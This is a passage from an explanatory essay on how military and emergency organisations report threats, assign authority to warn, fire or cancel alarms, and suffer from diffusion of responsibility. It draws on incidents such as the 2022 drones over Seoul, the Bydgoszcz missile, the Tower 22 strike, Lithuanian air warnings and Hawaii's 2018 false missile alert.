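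It is not certain that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. People above him would have had to accept the warning and order a launch, and they too could have asked what the radars showed.

### North Korean drones over Seoul, 2022

On 26 December 2022, five small North Korean drones crossed into South Korea, and one reached northern Seoul. South Korean forces shot none of them down. The Joint Chiefs inspected their own response and reported to parliament a month later. The early times below come from Asia Economy's *North Korea Drone Response Situation Communication, Power Operation, and Training 'Overall Inadequate'*, and the later ones come from Yang and Jang.

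| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:19 a.m. | An air-defence unit under the 1st Corps, which guards part of the border, notices a track |
| 10:25 | The unit identifies it as a drone |
| About 10:50 | The Capital Defense Command, which protects Seoul, becomes aware of a drone |
| 11:00 | The 1st Corps passes word by landline telephone |
| 11:36 | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs learns of the intrusion |
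| About noon | The order for anti-drone readiness, called "Durumi", goes out |
| 12:12 p.m. | The chairman reports to the president |

The inspectors told parliament that the readiness order came about an hour and a half after the track was first judged anomalous. They gave no clock time, but that puts the order at around noon. According to Yang's *Military to Conduct Joint Air Defense Drill on 29th*, the Air Force Operations Command issued it.

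The 1st Corps had faster channels than a telephone. It did not use the air-defence network, the military's shared information system or the rapid situation network, which exists for this purpose. It could have informed several headquarters at once through any of these. The phone call came 35 minutes after the unit had identified the drone.

The late call accounts for little more than a third of the delay. Nearly an hour passed between the call and the readiness order, although at least one higher headquarters knew by then. The inspectors found that the forces relied mostly on equipment operators for the first assessment and failed to judge promptly whether the conditions for the readiness order, Durumi, had been met. They also blamed unrealistic training, which had used a helicopter much larger than the drones as the enemy aircraft. A stricter reporting deadline would have helped only with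 the first 35 minutes, and reducing the rest of the delay would have required a deadline for deciding whether to issue the order.

The Joint Chiefs gave spoken or written warnings to about ten officers, partly for late reporting, according to Asia Economy's *Drone Inspection Results... Controversy Over 'Self-Audit and Self-Discipline' Again*. The commanders of the 1st Corps, the Capital Defense Command and the Air Force Operations Command received written warnings. Because so many officers were warned, it is hard to tell which delay the Joint Chiefs thought mattered most.

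### The missile in the Polish forest, 2022–2023

In Poland, the dispute was over whether a report had ever arrived. On 16 December 2022, during a barrage against Ukraine, a Russian Kh-55 cruise missile with no warhead flew halfway across Poland and came down near Bydgoszcz, a city of more than 300,000 people. A woman out riding found the wreck the following April (Sierakowski, 2023).

According to Polish Radio's *Defence minister says army failed to report 'military object' entering Poland* (2023), the defence minister, Mariusz Błaszczak, said on 11 May 2023 that Ukraine had warned Poland's air operations command of a possible missile and that Polish and American aircraft had taken off. The command then told its superior, the operational commander, General Tomasz Piotrowski, that an unidentified object had entered Polish airspace. Błaszczak said that the reporting stopped with Piotrowski,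 who told neither him nor the Government Security Centre, which coordinates crisis response. The operational report that the minister received for 16 December recorded no violation of Polish airspace.

The generals disagreed but gave few details. General Rajmund Andrzejczak, chief of the general staff, said he had informed his superiors properly and had nothing to reproach himself for. According to Notes from Poland (2023), he would not say exactly when he had informed them. In a statement quoted in Polish Radio's *'Let's not allow ourselves to be divided'* (2023), Piotrowski appealed for calm and unity but did not answer the charge. The prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, said he had learned of the incident only in late April. According to China-CEE Institute's *Poland political briefing* (2023), the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported in June that word of an "unidentified object" had reached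 him and the defence minister's duty service on 16 December, which Morawiecki denied.

A fuller account came in 2024, after a change of government, when Cezary Tomczyk, by then a deputy defence minister, answered questions in parliament. He was not a neutral witness. As an opposition politician he had announced a criminal complaint against Błaszczak over the same affair, as TVN24 reported. But he gave dates and described documents, which others can check. In his account, reported by TVP Info, events ran as follows:

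- **16 December:** Piotrowski phoned Błaszczak about a missile approaching the border. That day's written report did say that nothing had crossed.
- **17 December:** The next daily report recorded the incident. The ministry's leaders did not read it, because under an arrangement dating from 2018 the minister saw weekly reports only.
- **19 December:** The search ended.
- **23 December:** Staff finished a weekly report. It described about 20 minutes of tracking inside Poland, the loss of the signal near Bydgoszcz, and the dispatch of fighters and a police patrol.
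- **2 January:** Błaszczak signed that report and marked it *ad acta*, meaning for the files.

If these dates are right, each side had told part of the truth, because the minister had received a report of no violation and the military had later reported one. Tomasz Siemoniak, an opposition politician and former defence minister, had already argued in June 2023 that if Błaszczak knew nothing, it was because his own ministerial system had kept him from knowing, according to PAP's *Opposition files no-confidence motion against defence minister* (2023).

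The military can fairly claim that it recorded the incident, but this may not have fulfilled its duty to report. The first report wrongly said that the sky was clear, and a correction in the next day's routine paperwork was unlikely to reach anyone who had already read that. An officer who finds that an urgent report was false should contact the same recipient directly and make sure that they understand the correction. The minister's weekly reporting arrangement made the problem worse. Weekly reports are a reasonable way to follow trends, but he signed this one two weeks after the search had ended.

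Doubt about what the object was may have contributed. Another deputy minister, Marcin Ociepa, said in May 2023 that it had been unclear what the radar had shown, according to European Pravda's *Bydgoszcz Incident* (2023). Although that might excuse an officer for not calling the object a missile, it is a weak excuse for reporting no violation, because an unidentified object that vanishes from radar deep inside a country is worth reporting whatever it turns out to be.

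Both generals resigned in October 2023, and the general staff's spokesperson declined to explain why, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Poland's top generals resigned*. In July 2025, prosecutors were still trying to establish the missile's exact time and path, and they turned to university engineers after a study of lichen on the debris failed, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Poland still investigating fall of Russian missile near Bydgoszcz in December 2022* (2025).

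Poland has since handled such incidents faster. After an airspace violation in December 2023, the new prime minister, Donald Tusk, met the military commanders and briefed the public the same day, according to the Polish government's *Briefing following information on violation of Polish airspace* (2023). After Russian missiles fell in Poland on a Friday in November 2026, prosecutors opened an investigation by the following Monday, Radio ZET reported in *Śledztwo po upadku rosyjskich rakiet w Polsce. Znamy szczegóły* (2026).

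Bejda (2024), a deputy defence minister, told the member of parliament Błaszczak in a written reply that the Operational Command had informed the ministry's duty service about a missile in March 2024 by classified telephone and email, as procedure required. The reply does not specify when the duty service must wake the minister.

### Reporting up and reporting sideways

A report to a superior is usually meant to obtain a decision. The superior can give the reporter orders, ask for more information and punish a failure to report. A report to a neighbouring command or another agency is meant to let the recipient protect itself under its own authority. Neither side can normally order the other to report or to listen, so the duty to report has to come from a shared superior or an agreement between them. Orders can easily omit this duty because each headquarters writes them mainly for its own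 people.

In December 2022 the Capital Defense Command was the command that most needed a direct report from the 1st Corps, because it defends Seoul and the drone was heading there. South Korea had no system for passing information between the two in real time, according to C-UAS Hub, a trade site on drone defence. The Capital Defense Command was not on the air-defence network until January 2023. It detected the drone itself, 25 minutes after the corps' unit had identified it. The defence minister, Lee Jong-seop, admitted that the two had shared information poorly, in remarks reported by The Korea Times (2023). Even if the corps had reported upward perfectly, the Capital Defense Command would still have depended on a higher headquarters to relay the warning.

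In Hawaii in 1941, the same weakness affected both the Army and the Navy. The Navy had no liaison officer at the Army's information centre. Shortly before 7:00 on 7 December, the destroyer USS Ward reported that it had attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance. Naval officers were still checking the report when the raid began, and nobody had told the Army. The Army did not give the fleet the Opana radar track in time to help find the Japanese carriers. The track pointed north, but much of the American search went in other directions.

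A neighbour also needs a fuller message than a superior does, because it knows less about the situation. On the day the missile fell in Poland, a lieutenant colonel phoned the police in Nakło nad Notecią, a town near Bydgoszcz. According to TVN24's police sources, the officer mentioned an "air incident" and an unidentified flying object that might have come down, but did not mention a missile, and gave a very large search area some way from the actual site. The police could do little with this report. They sent a patrol, which found nothing, and the military supplied no better information in the following months.

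North American missile warning puts the commands on one conference call, but most units talk to their neighbours one at a time, and a message from a neighbour may then need to go up to a superior. In July 2026 South Korean forces mistook an American spy drone near the border for an enemy aircraft and came close to preparing to shoot it down, according to The Korea Times' *Questions arise over possible communication gap between allies after US drone incident* (2026). A review found procedural failings on both sides. The Americans had given notice of the flight, but a South Korean officer did not pass it up because he thought it was within the corps' discretion, as reported in The Korea Times' *Military seeks closer coordination with US forces after drone misidentification* (2026). A duty to report threats would not have covered that notice, since it concerned a friendly aircraft, but the commanders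 above him still needed it to interpret their own sensor data.

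## Who may sound an alarm, act on it or cancel it

A person who learns of a threat may have any of four powers: to warn people to take cover, to investigate, to use force, and to declare the danger over. A mistake does much more harm with some of these powers than with others. When South Korean forces mistook an American drone for an enemy aircraft in July 2026, an order to fire could have destroyed an ally's aircraft, whereas an order to take cover would have taken a few minutes of some soldiers' time. Someone can therefore be allowed to sound the alarm without being allowed to fire.

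### What a mistake with each power costs

| Power | Cost of using it wrongly | Cost of not using it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Warn people to take cover | Lost sleep and work, and less trust in the next warning | Deaths and injuries that shelter would have prevented |
| Investigate | A wasted patrol or flight | A decision based on poor information |
| Use force | Destruction of a friendly or civilian aircraft | The attack succeeds |
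| Declare the danger over | People leave shelter while the danger lasts | Needless fear and disruption |

The rule for deciding whether a report is worth making also works for warnings. Suppose, on an invented scale, that sending a whole base to shelter causes 1 unit of harm and that doing so before a real attack prevents 1,000 units. The base should then take cover whenever the chance of an attack is above one in 1,000.

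Force needs a slightly different sum, because most of the harm arises only if the target turns out to be friendly. If shooting down a friendly aircraft costs 500 and stopping a real attack saves 1,000, firing is worthwhile when

*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 500,

where *p* is the chance that the target is hostile. This holds when *p* is more than one in three.

An early warning also lets the officer who controls the weapons require more certainty about the target before firing. If everyone is already in a bunker, stopping the attack might save only 200 people instead of 1,000, and *p* would then have to exceed 500 / 700, or about 71 percent.

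An all-clear needs much stronger evidence than a warning. If people should take cover when the chance of an attack is above one in 1,000, they should stay under cover until the chance falls below that. One radar contact can be enough to suspect an attack, but ruling out a second drone takes information from other sensors and neighbouring units. An all-clear that comes too early brings people back into danger. This risk also arises in the case of Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, described below. The exception is a warning sent by mistake, because the sender knows there was never a threat and has no reason to wait.

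In the hypothetical night shift, these consequences suggest that the private should be able to sound the base alarm, while the captain keeps control of the weapons and the all-clear. If the private keeps sounding the alarm for birds, people may stop getting out of bed. That risk is a good reason to choose the trigger carefully, but a weak reason to make the alarm depend on a captain who may not answer the phone.

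Orders that forbid anyone to give a warning until an investigation is finished are dangerous, because the people at risk lose the time the investigation takes. Investigating does little harm in itself, and a crew can usually investigate and give a warning at the same time.

### Tower 22

Tower 22 is a small American base in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq. On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit its living quarters and killed three Army reservists, Staff Sergeant William Rivers and Sergeants Kennedy Sanders and Breonna Moffett. The attack injured more than 70 other people. The fullest public account comes from The Washington Post (2025), which obtained the Army's investigation under the Freedom of Information Act. The investigation fills more than 4,500 pages, but the Army withheld over half of them and redacted much of the rest.

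| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Just after 4:00 a.m. | The base receives an intelligence report that a Telegram channel linked to local militias has posted about plans for a drone attack |
| 5:30 | The night crew watches an American surveillance drone finish its flight |
| 5:31 | The radar screen shows an unknown object approaching from the south |
| 5:35 | The attack drone explodes in the living quarters |

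Most of the 350 troops were asleep. After the intelligence report, about 90 minutes before the strike, the base's second-in-command told the watch team to "stay vigilant". That gave the team nothing definite to do. A more useful order would have been to sound the alarm for any unidentified object heading towards the base until daylight. When such an object appeared, nobody judged it to be a threat or ordered people to take cover.

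Investigators found that the crew in the operations centre were confused about their roles and responsibilities. An enlisted leader led the night shift instead of an officer, although an attack was most likely during that shift. As a result, the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions", even when the base was in imminent danger.

This finding concerns what the crew believed, and leaves open whether their orders kept them from sounding the alarm or nobody had made clear that they could. Although the result may be the same either way, a crew without authority needs a new order, while a crew unsure of its authority needs practice in using it. Investigators called the base's battle drills inadequate, which suggests that a lack of practice was at least part of the problem.

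Rank alone should not have mattered, because a commander can give the authority to sound an alarm to whoever holds a particular post, whether a sergeant or a major. The Army responded partly by assigning more leaders to the base. That helps only while one of them is in the room, or if they have told the crew what it may do without them.

#### Other explanations

The crew told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens. They described two other objects, which they had taken for birds or judged too far away to matter. They may therefore never have considered what they were allowed to do. In that case, clearer authority would have helped only alongside a rule that required less judgment, such as taking cover for any unidentified object on course for the base.

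Several things made good judgment harder. The radars did not classify objects as drones or anything else. The crew worked 12-hour shifts, and investigators cited "cumulative exhaustion". The Army has since cut the night shift to eight hours. The unknown object appeared as the American drone was landing, when both the crew and a powerful surveillance camera were following the American drone. The attackers may have planned this timing, since the base had a limited view of incoming threats during a landing.

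The day after the strike, two American officials told reporters of preliminary findings that the enemy drone had been mistaken for the returning American one (The New York Times, *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*). In the Army investigators' later account, the friendly drone was mainly a distraction. That changes the remedy from better tracking of friendly aircraft to assigning someone whose only job is to watch for everything else.

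According to the investigators, an unknown object appeared on the radar screen four minutes before the explosion, but the crew's statements leave some doubt about whether anyone could have recognised it as a drone.

Four months before the attack on Tower 22, Army Central, which oversees the Army's operations in the Middle East, had also refused the base an air-defence system that could shoot down drones. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. The base had asked for a radar that was better at detecting drones but did not get it. Its only counter-drone defences were electronic systems meant to disable drones or throw them off course.

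The refusals matter for judging the crew because they had little force to use, which made the power to warn their most valuable one. The Post pointed out that the findings seemed contradictory, since investigators faulted the base's leaders for failing to "visualize risk" when senior commanders had underestimated the same risk. The Sanders family learned that four officers faced disciplinary action, but the investigation does not identify them, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone was held accountable for refusing the equipment.

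#### Whether a warning would have helped

The investigation concluded that the attack was most likely preventable. Many of the people asleep could probably have reached a bunker in four minutes. The U.S. Army's *The Hometown Heroes of Tower 22* describes a specialist who was asleep about 15 metres from the point of impact. His roommate woke him, and the two ran to the nearest bunker. On the way they shouted "Take Cover!" to others, which they could do without anyone's permission.

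A warning also needs a way to reach people. A soldier told The Intercept (2024) that small outposts in Jordan, Syria and Iraq relied on secure phone calls from outside for warnings, which troops sometimes passed on by knocking on doors. Four minutes would hardly be enough to wake 350 people that way. Tower 22 did have a loudspeaker, which staff used after the attack to call for blood donors.

A false alarm would have done much less harm by comparison. Keeping 350 people awake for ten minutes means about 58 hours of lost sleep in total. Sounding the alarm for every flock of birds would soon exhaust the people on a base, but that night the base had a specific warning of a drone attack, which made even a doubtful contact more likely to be real.

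The all-clear at Tower 22 was risky too, because survivors then left the bunkers to search the wreckage when more drones might have been on the way. Another did approach some time later, and air defences at an American base 13 miles away in Syria shot it down. But waiting would also have been risky for the people lying wounded under the rubble. An all-clear need not apply to everybody at once, since rescuers may reasonably go out before the danger has passed while everyone else stays under cover.

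### Warning the public in Lithuania

A public warning reaches far more people than a base alarm and can close an airport, so a government has more reason to check an alert before passing it on. Lithuania, which borders Belarus and the Russian region of Kaliningrad, reduces the harm from a mistake by using two levels of air warning. Yellow means people should stay calm and identify a safe place, and red means they should go to shelter.

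At 4:05 a.m. on Sunday 13 September 2026, Lithuanian air force radars detected an object near the town of Varėna. It had probably come from Belarus, and it crossed Lithuania into Kaliningrad. Nobody warned residents or sent up fighters. At 12:59 p.m. that day, after another radar contact, the authorities issued a yellow warning for Vilnius and nearby districts. NATO fighters found a flock of birds. The warning lasted 38 minutes, halted operations at Vilnius Airport and affected three flights (Daily Baltic, *Minister questions response to unidentified object crossing Lithuania*, 2026).

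The defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, thought the response to the birds was appropriate and criticised the silence that morning. He said it was better to respond as a precaution and then confirm that there had been no threat.

Vilmantas Vitkauskas, head of the National Crisis Management Centre, answered that the object had held a steady course, that the military had tracked it throughout, and that it had posed no threat to people in Lithuania. He thought it might have been a stray drone or a smuggler's aircraft, but did not rule out a hostile reconnaissance flight, according to Lrytas' *NKVC vadovas V. Vitkauskas sureagavo į sekmadienio įvykius* (2026). The army's commander, Raimundas Vaikšnoras, said the military followed a system of indicators that it had agreed, tested and approved in advance, according to kl.lt's *Po klausimų apie gyventojų perspėjimą* (2026).

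On Monday Kaunas called the military's answers unsatisfactory and asked for a timeline and a group of experts, according to Daily Baltic's *Defense minister demands answers after drone incident* (2026). But he also said that the military's response satisfied him and that he still trusted Vaikšnoras.

The military had a reasonable case for not warning the public. Lithuania had recorded 22 unmanned smuggling flights in the first 13 days of that month, and alerts for every flight would soon have lost their effect. An object on a steady course for Kaliningrad was also likely to leave. But an aircraft can turn or fall before it gets there. Officials could not rule out a hostile flight, so they were relying on the object's course to judge whether it was a threat. It left harmlessly, but that does not prove the decision was sound.

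If the crew followed the approved indicators, the minister was in effect objecting to the indicators. Whoever approved them had decided in advance, perhaps implicitly, that an unidentified object on a steady course towards the border did not justify waking people. The government could change that rule or use the yellow warning for such cases. A yellow warning requires little action from people, but it would still wake them at 4 a.m.

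Two days later another drone entered from Belarus. This time the authorities warned residents in good time and NATO forces shot it down, according to the minister's account in Lrytas' *Kaunas provided more information on the downed drone* (2026).

The next incident went less well. At about 6 a.m. on 18 October, radar operators saw a signal moving north from Poland. Fighters took off at 6:15, but bad weather kept the pilots from seeing the object, and the signal later vanished. The object, a drone, crashed in the northern district of Pasvalys and damaged a moving car, whose occupant was unhurt. Two northern counties received a red warning. Kaunas, who received only a yellow one, called it "unacceptable" that warnings had gone only to the north, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania probes why drone alerts did not reach all residents* (2026).

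According to Daily Baltic's *Military assessment delayed Lithuania's air danger alerts* (2026), the crisis centre said the messages went out slightly late because the military was still assessing the situation. Waiting for the assessment may be justified for a red warning, which sends the population of whole counties to shelter. A yellow warning could go out as soon as the assessment begins, then be raised to red or cancelled depending on the result. A time limit on the assessment, one of the designs discussed below, would also curb delays.

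The crash also weakens the military's reasoning in September, because it showed that a drone crossing the country can come down on the way.

It is harder to tell who was accountable for the delay, because at least three bodies were involved and each can have a plausible account of its own part even when the warning arrives late. The military assessed the threat, and the crisis centre explained the lateness. Officials also planned to ask the Fire and Rescue Department why messages might not have gone out on time.

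### Withdrawing a false alert in Hawaii

Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018 is a civilian case but has an unusually detailed public timeline. On 13 January, staff at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency were running a drill during a change of shift. One employee chose the live missile alert from a menu instead of the test version, and clicked to confirm. At 8:07 a.m., phones across the state received a warning that a ballistic missile was inbound and that this was not a drill.

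The agency knew almost at once that the alert was false. Staff told a caller so at 8:07 and began telling the counties at 8:09. But the public received no correction through the phone and broadcast alert systems until 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the official investigation, shows how staff spent that time.

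| Time | What staff did |
|---|---|
| 8:07–8:26 | Told counties, police and news media that the alert was false, stopped it from reaching more phones (8:13), and posted corrections on Twitter and Facebook |
| 8:26–8:30 | Tried to reach the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), decided on the type of message (8:27), and got through to FEMA on the second call |
| 8:30–8:45 | Wrote the message and sent it |

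Oliveira, a retired brigadier general, found that the state agency wrongly believed it had to consult FEMA before sending the correction. A federal inspector general later agreed, reporting that the message was "at the full discretion" of the agency (quoted in Civil Beat, 2018). Officials had chosen to wait until they had spoken to FEMA.

The agency had the authority to cancel the alert but did not know it, so people sheltering from a missile were no better off than if it had lacked that authority. The crew at Tower 22 may also have had authority they did not know about, though there the doubt delayed a warning rather than a cancellation.

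The mistaken belief explains only part of the delay. The timeline shows that staff spent four of the 38 minutes trying to reach FEMA. The belief may also have discouraged them from starting on a correction earlier, but the timeline doesn't show whether it did. They spent most of the remaining time telling people one by one and writing a message that nobody had prepared in advance.

The agency's 20-step checklist for a missile attack covered what to do if the military determined that a missile would miss Hawaii, or if the expected time of impact passed without news, but not what to do if an alert was sent in error. Staff could cancel the alert to keep it from reaching phones that had been switched off or out of range, but cancelling sent no message to people who had already read it. A later state action plan, PreventionWeb's *All-hazards preparedness improvement action plan and report*, identified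 the lack of a system for handling false alerts as the main cause of the delay. Oliveira noted that one branch of the agency had already seen the need for an all-clear message.

Anyone who can send a warning should therefore also have a ready-made correction and clear permission to send it. Someone who has picked the wrong item from a menu already knows the warning is a mistake. It can still make sense to end a real warning slowly, because an officer who sounds the alarm for an unknown radar contact may need help to establish that the sky is clear.

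Hawaii added an all-clear option to the menu within two weeks. It also began requiring two people to activate or verify a missile alert, according to the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). A second person would probably have caught this error, and a false missile warning to an entire state does enough harm to justify the check. The same rule would work poorly at a small base at night, when the second person may be asleep or checking a generator.

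### Who may act against drones over American bases

The power to use force raises harder legal questions, especially at home, where a drone over a military base may belong to a hobbyist and may fall on people nearby if it is brought down. In the United States, the main law is section 130i of title 10 of the US Code, which lets the Secretary of Defense authorise action against drones that threaten "covered" sites. These are sites tied to one of nine missions, such as nuclear deterrence, missile defence or national air defence.

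The latest completed review of how this works is *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General issued on 20 January 2026. Inspectors visited ten sites that had experienced drone incursions and interviewed officials from 35 organisations. They found more than 20 departmental documents on countering drones, and some of the requirements contradicted each other.

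The Defense Department could not always say which sites were covered. In May 2025 its policy office and the military services kept separate lists that disagreed. Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, where three-quarters of the world's F-35 pilots train, was not covered because officials believed that training fell outside the nine missions. Army Times' *Bureaucratic confusion leaves DOD sites exposed to drones, DOD IG says* reports that Plant 42, an aircraft factory in California, was on the Air Force's list, but that Air Force officials told the inspectors it was not covered and Defense Department officials could not say either way. At a shipbuilding site in Newport News, Virginia, Navy officials said that covered status would not be enough, because the guards were contractors and could not legally operate counter-drone systems.

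A covered site also needed approval to operate its equipment. Under a 2020 policy, officials had to buy the equipment and test it in an operational setting before they could apply for this approval. Each service had its own application procedure. The inspectors found that a large percentage of installations had no approval.

Every American installation, covered or not, may respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A commander who sees a drone diving at a barracks may therefore act. Most incursions are less clear, because a drone hovering over a runway might be filming it, preparing an attack or lost. The commander would then have to decide whether it had shown hostile intent, and might understandably hesitate, because a wrong decision can lead to legal trouble. According to Army Times, Army and RAND researchers who ran wargames found that some base commanders could legally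 shoot down a drone while others might face prosecution for it.

The department replied that it had already acted. On 8 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed guidance that widened the area commanders may defend around their bases, classed unauthorised drone surveillance of a base as a threat, and let senior service leaders decide which sites are covered. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon broadens counter-drone authorities in bid to shore up vulnerable U.S. bases* (2026) also quoted a spokesman for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Army-led body that coordinates counter-drone work, as saying that some of the inspectors' information was 18 months old. Classing surveillance as a threat helps commanders most, because they have to guess much less about a hovering drone's intent.

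Fox News noted that the inspectors did not assess the new guidance. They had recommended a single policy with clear roles, responsibilities and authorities, and had said they would close the recommendation once officials documented that the agreed actions were complete. On 24 February 2026 they notified the task force that they had closed it, according to Joint Interagency Task Force 401's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months* (2026). Documents can show that a clear policy exists, but they are weaker evidence that the people on duty know what it allows.

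In April 2026 the inspectors announced a follow-up evaluation that might have tested this. It was to examine how far the services had carried out the task force's policy, including its guidance on using counter-drone systems. In June, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Reannouncement of the Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) changed the objective to finding gaps in how well the systems work together, which is mainly a question about equipment.

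Hegseth went further in a memorandum dated 28 September 2026, which requires officials who review counter-drone requests to treat any delay as an operational risk. It also orders a faster, department-wide process for approving tested systems, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). This discourages officials from leaving requests unanswered, which they seldom have to answer for in many approval systems, though they may have to answer for approving a dangerous device. The memorandum mostly concerns decisions made weeks or months before a drone appears. Once one does, bases must also work with civilian authorities, and in November 2026 US agencies signed an agreement on countering unauthorised drones without endangering civilians, according to *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*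 (Vincent, 2026).

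## Alerts sent to several people and owned by none

On the invented night shift, the only officer with the authority to sound the alarm missed the alert because they had left the phone on a desk. Sending alerts to two officers could help, but each may do less when they know the other is also able or expected to act. This tendency is called diffusion of responsibility. If it is strong enough, more alerts will go unanswered with two recipients than with one.

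### When a second recipient makes things worse

Suppose that an officer who receives alerts alone ignores 10 percent of them. If a second officer is equally careful and their lapses are independent, both ignore the same alert only 1 percent of the time:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

Now suppose that each officer counts on the other and so ignores 40 percent. The share that both ignore rises to 16 percent, which is worse than one officer alone:

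0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

Let *q* be the share of alerts that a sole recipient ignores and *r* the share that each of two recipients ignores. Adding the second recipient helps only if *r*² is smaller than *q*.

| Share a sole recipient ignores | Share each of two can ignore before the pair does worse |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 45% |

If two officers each ignore 10 percent of alerts when alone and 30 percent when paired, both will ignore the same alert only 9 percent of the time, provided their lapses are independent. Under that assumption, diffusion of responsibility has to be strong to do harm.

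The two officers' lapses often won't be independent. Both officers may be in the same meeting, or the same false alarms may have taught both to ignore the radar (alarm fatigue, discussed in the next section). If each ignores 40 percent of alerts and they always ignore the same ones, the pair misses 40 percent of them. The calculation also leaves out delay. Each officer may wait a minute to see whether the other acts, and a minute was a quarter of the warning time at Tower 22.

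### The experiment behind the idea

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) set out to explain a New York Times report that 38 people had watched from their apartments as a man killed Kitty Genovese, and that none of them had called the police. Later research showed that the newspaper had exaggerated both the number of witnesses and their inaction, but their experimental results do not depend on the story.

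The subjects were 72 students at New York University, 59 of them women. Each sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom, supposedly with other students about the problems of college life. The other voices were all recordings. The experimenter said he would not be listening. Only one microphone worked at a time, so nobody could discuss an emergency or find out what the others were doing about it.

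One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure, and stopped waiting after six minutes. They varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

| Other bystanders the student believed were listening | Students | Reported before the victim's voice was cut off | Average response time |
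|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but only 62 percent of those who believed four others were also listening did. Students who had not reported the seizure within three minutes after it ended never did.

These percentages describe one bystander's behaviour, whereas the victim needs only one of them to act. If each of *n* bystanders has a probability *P* of reporting in time, and they act independently, the probability that at least one of them reports is

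1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ.

With the figures in the table, this gives about 85 percent for one bystander, 86 percent for two and 84 percent for five. So by the time the victim's voice was cut off, the extra bystanders had added almost nothing to the chance of a report. Students who believed they were alone failed to report 15 percent of the time. By the earlier calculation, a pair would do worse than one such student if each member failed more than about 39 percent of the time. The experiment came very near that point, since students who believed there was one other bystander failed 38 percent of the time.

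Extra bystanders delayed help. Darley and Latané calculated that a victim with one bystander had about a 50 percent chance of being helped within 45 seconds of the fit starting, and a victim with five had no chance. Their groups were hypothetical, since each student was actually alone, and with 13 students in a condition the percentages are imprecise. But the delay matters more for military alerts than the final percentage, because people in a barracks may have only minutes to get out.

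The silent students were concerned. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and several asked whether the victim was all right. The researchers thought these students had not decided against helping but were still hesitating when time ran out. They suggested three reasons why the presence of other listeners might prolong the hesitation: the duty to help is shared, any blame is shared, and somebody else may already have gone for help. The students said that the presence of others had made no difference, so asking the members of a watch crew whether they rely on each other may reveal little about whether they do.

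#### How far the finding generalises

Later studies have narrowed the finding. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer and colleagues (2011) pooled several decades of experiments and confirmed that bystanders on average help less when others are present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because they are harder to mistake for something harmless. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot and colleagues (2020) examined security-camera footage of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

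The people on those streets could see each other and that nobody had stepped in yet. An officer who receives an electronic alert often cannot tell whether the other recipients have opened it, so the officer's position is closer to that of the students in separate rooms. The officer's task is also similar to theirs, since the students only had to report the emergency to someone who could deal with it.

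The students, however, were strangers with no assigned duty. A watchstander has orders, training and the prospect of punishment, all of which should reduce diffusion of responsibility. The accountability experiments described below partly address how much they reduce it. But orders can increase diffusion if they give several people the same duty.

### Two clinicians, one alert

The closest field evidence comes from a civilian setting, a US veterans' hospital in Houston and its five satellite clinics. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts there about seriously abnormal scans and X-rays. Each alert went to the clinician who had ordered the test. If someone other than the patient's regular primary-care clinician had ordered it, such as a trainee or a specialist, the primary-care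 clinician received a second alert as a safeguard.

After four weeks, the researchers checked whether anyone had acted on the result, such as by calling the patient or ordering another test. If the records showed no action, they phoned the clinicians to ask. When an alert went to two people, action by either one counted. In 92 cases, or 7.7 percent, nobody had acted in time. Eleven of those patients had a newly diagnosed cancer.

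| | Alerts | No timely follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to one clinician | 589 | 39 (6.6%) |
| Sent to two clinicians | 607 | 53 (8.7%) |

This difference is small enough to be chance (*p* = 0.17). The better-known result, an odds ratio, appears only after adjusting for other differences, such as the clinician's specialty and the type of scan. The odds here are the number of alerts without follow-up divided by the number with it. Before adjustment, they were about 1.35 times as high for alerts sent to two clinicians. After adjustment, they were 1.99 times as high, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.06 to 3.48. The true figure could therefore be anything from a trivial increase to more than a tripling.

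Emergency medicine may explain part of the change. Only 3 percent of its alerts lacked follow-up, compared with 9.5 percent in primary care. Tests ordered in an emergency department would usually have produced two alerts, so before the researchers adjusted for specialty, these cases probably made double alerts look safer than they were.

If two clinicians had each independently missed 6.6 percent of alerts, both would have missed only 0.4 percent, or about three of the 607. The actual number was 53. Even in the unadjusted figures, alerting two clinicians provided none of the protection that independent recipients would have given.

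Diffusion of responsibility would explain this. Singh and colleagues suggested that each clinician may have assumed the other was dealing with the result, and seven clinicians they phoned volunteered that the follow-up was someone else's job. But seven remarks are weak evidence, and the researchers had not set out to interview clinicians about their reasons.

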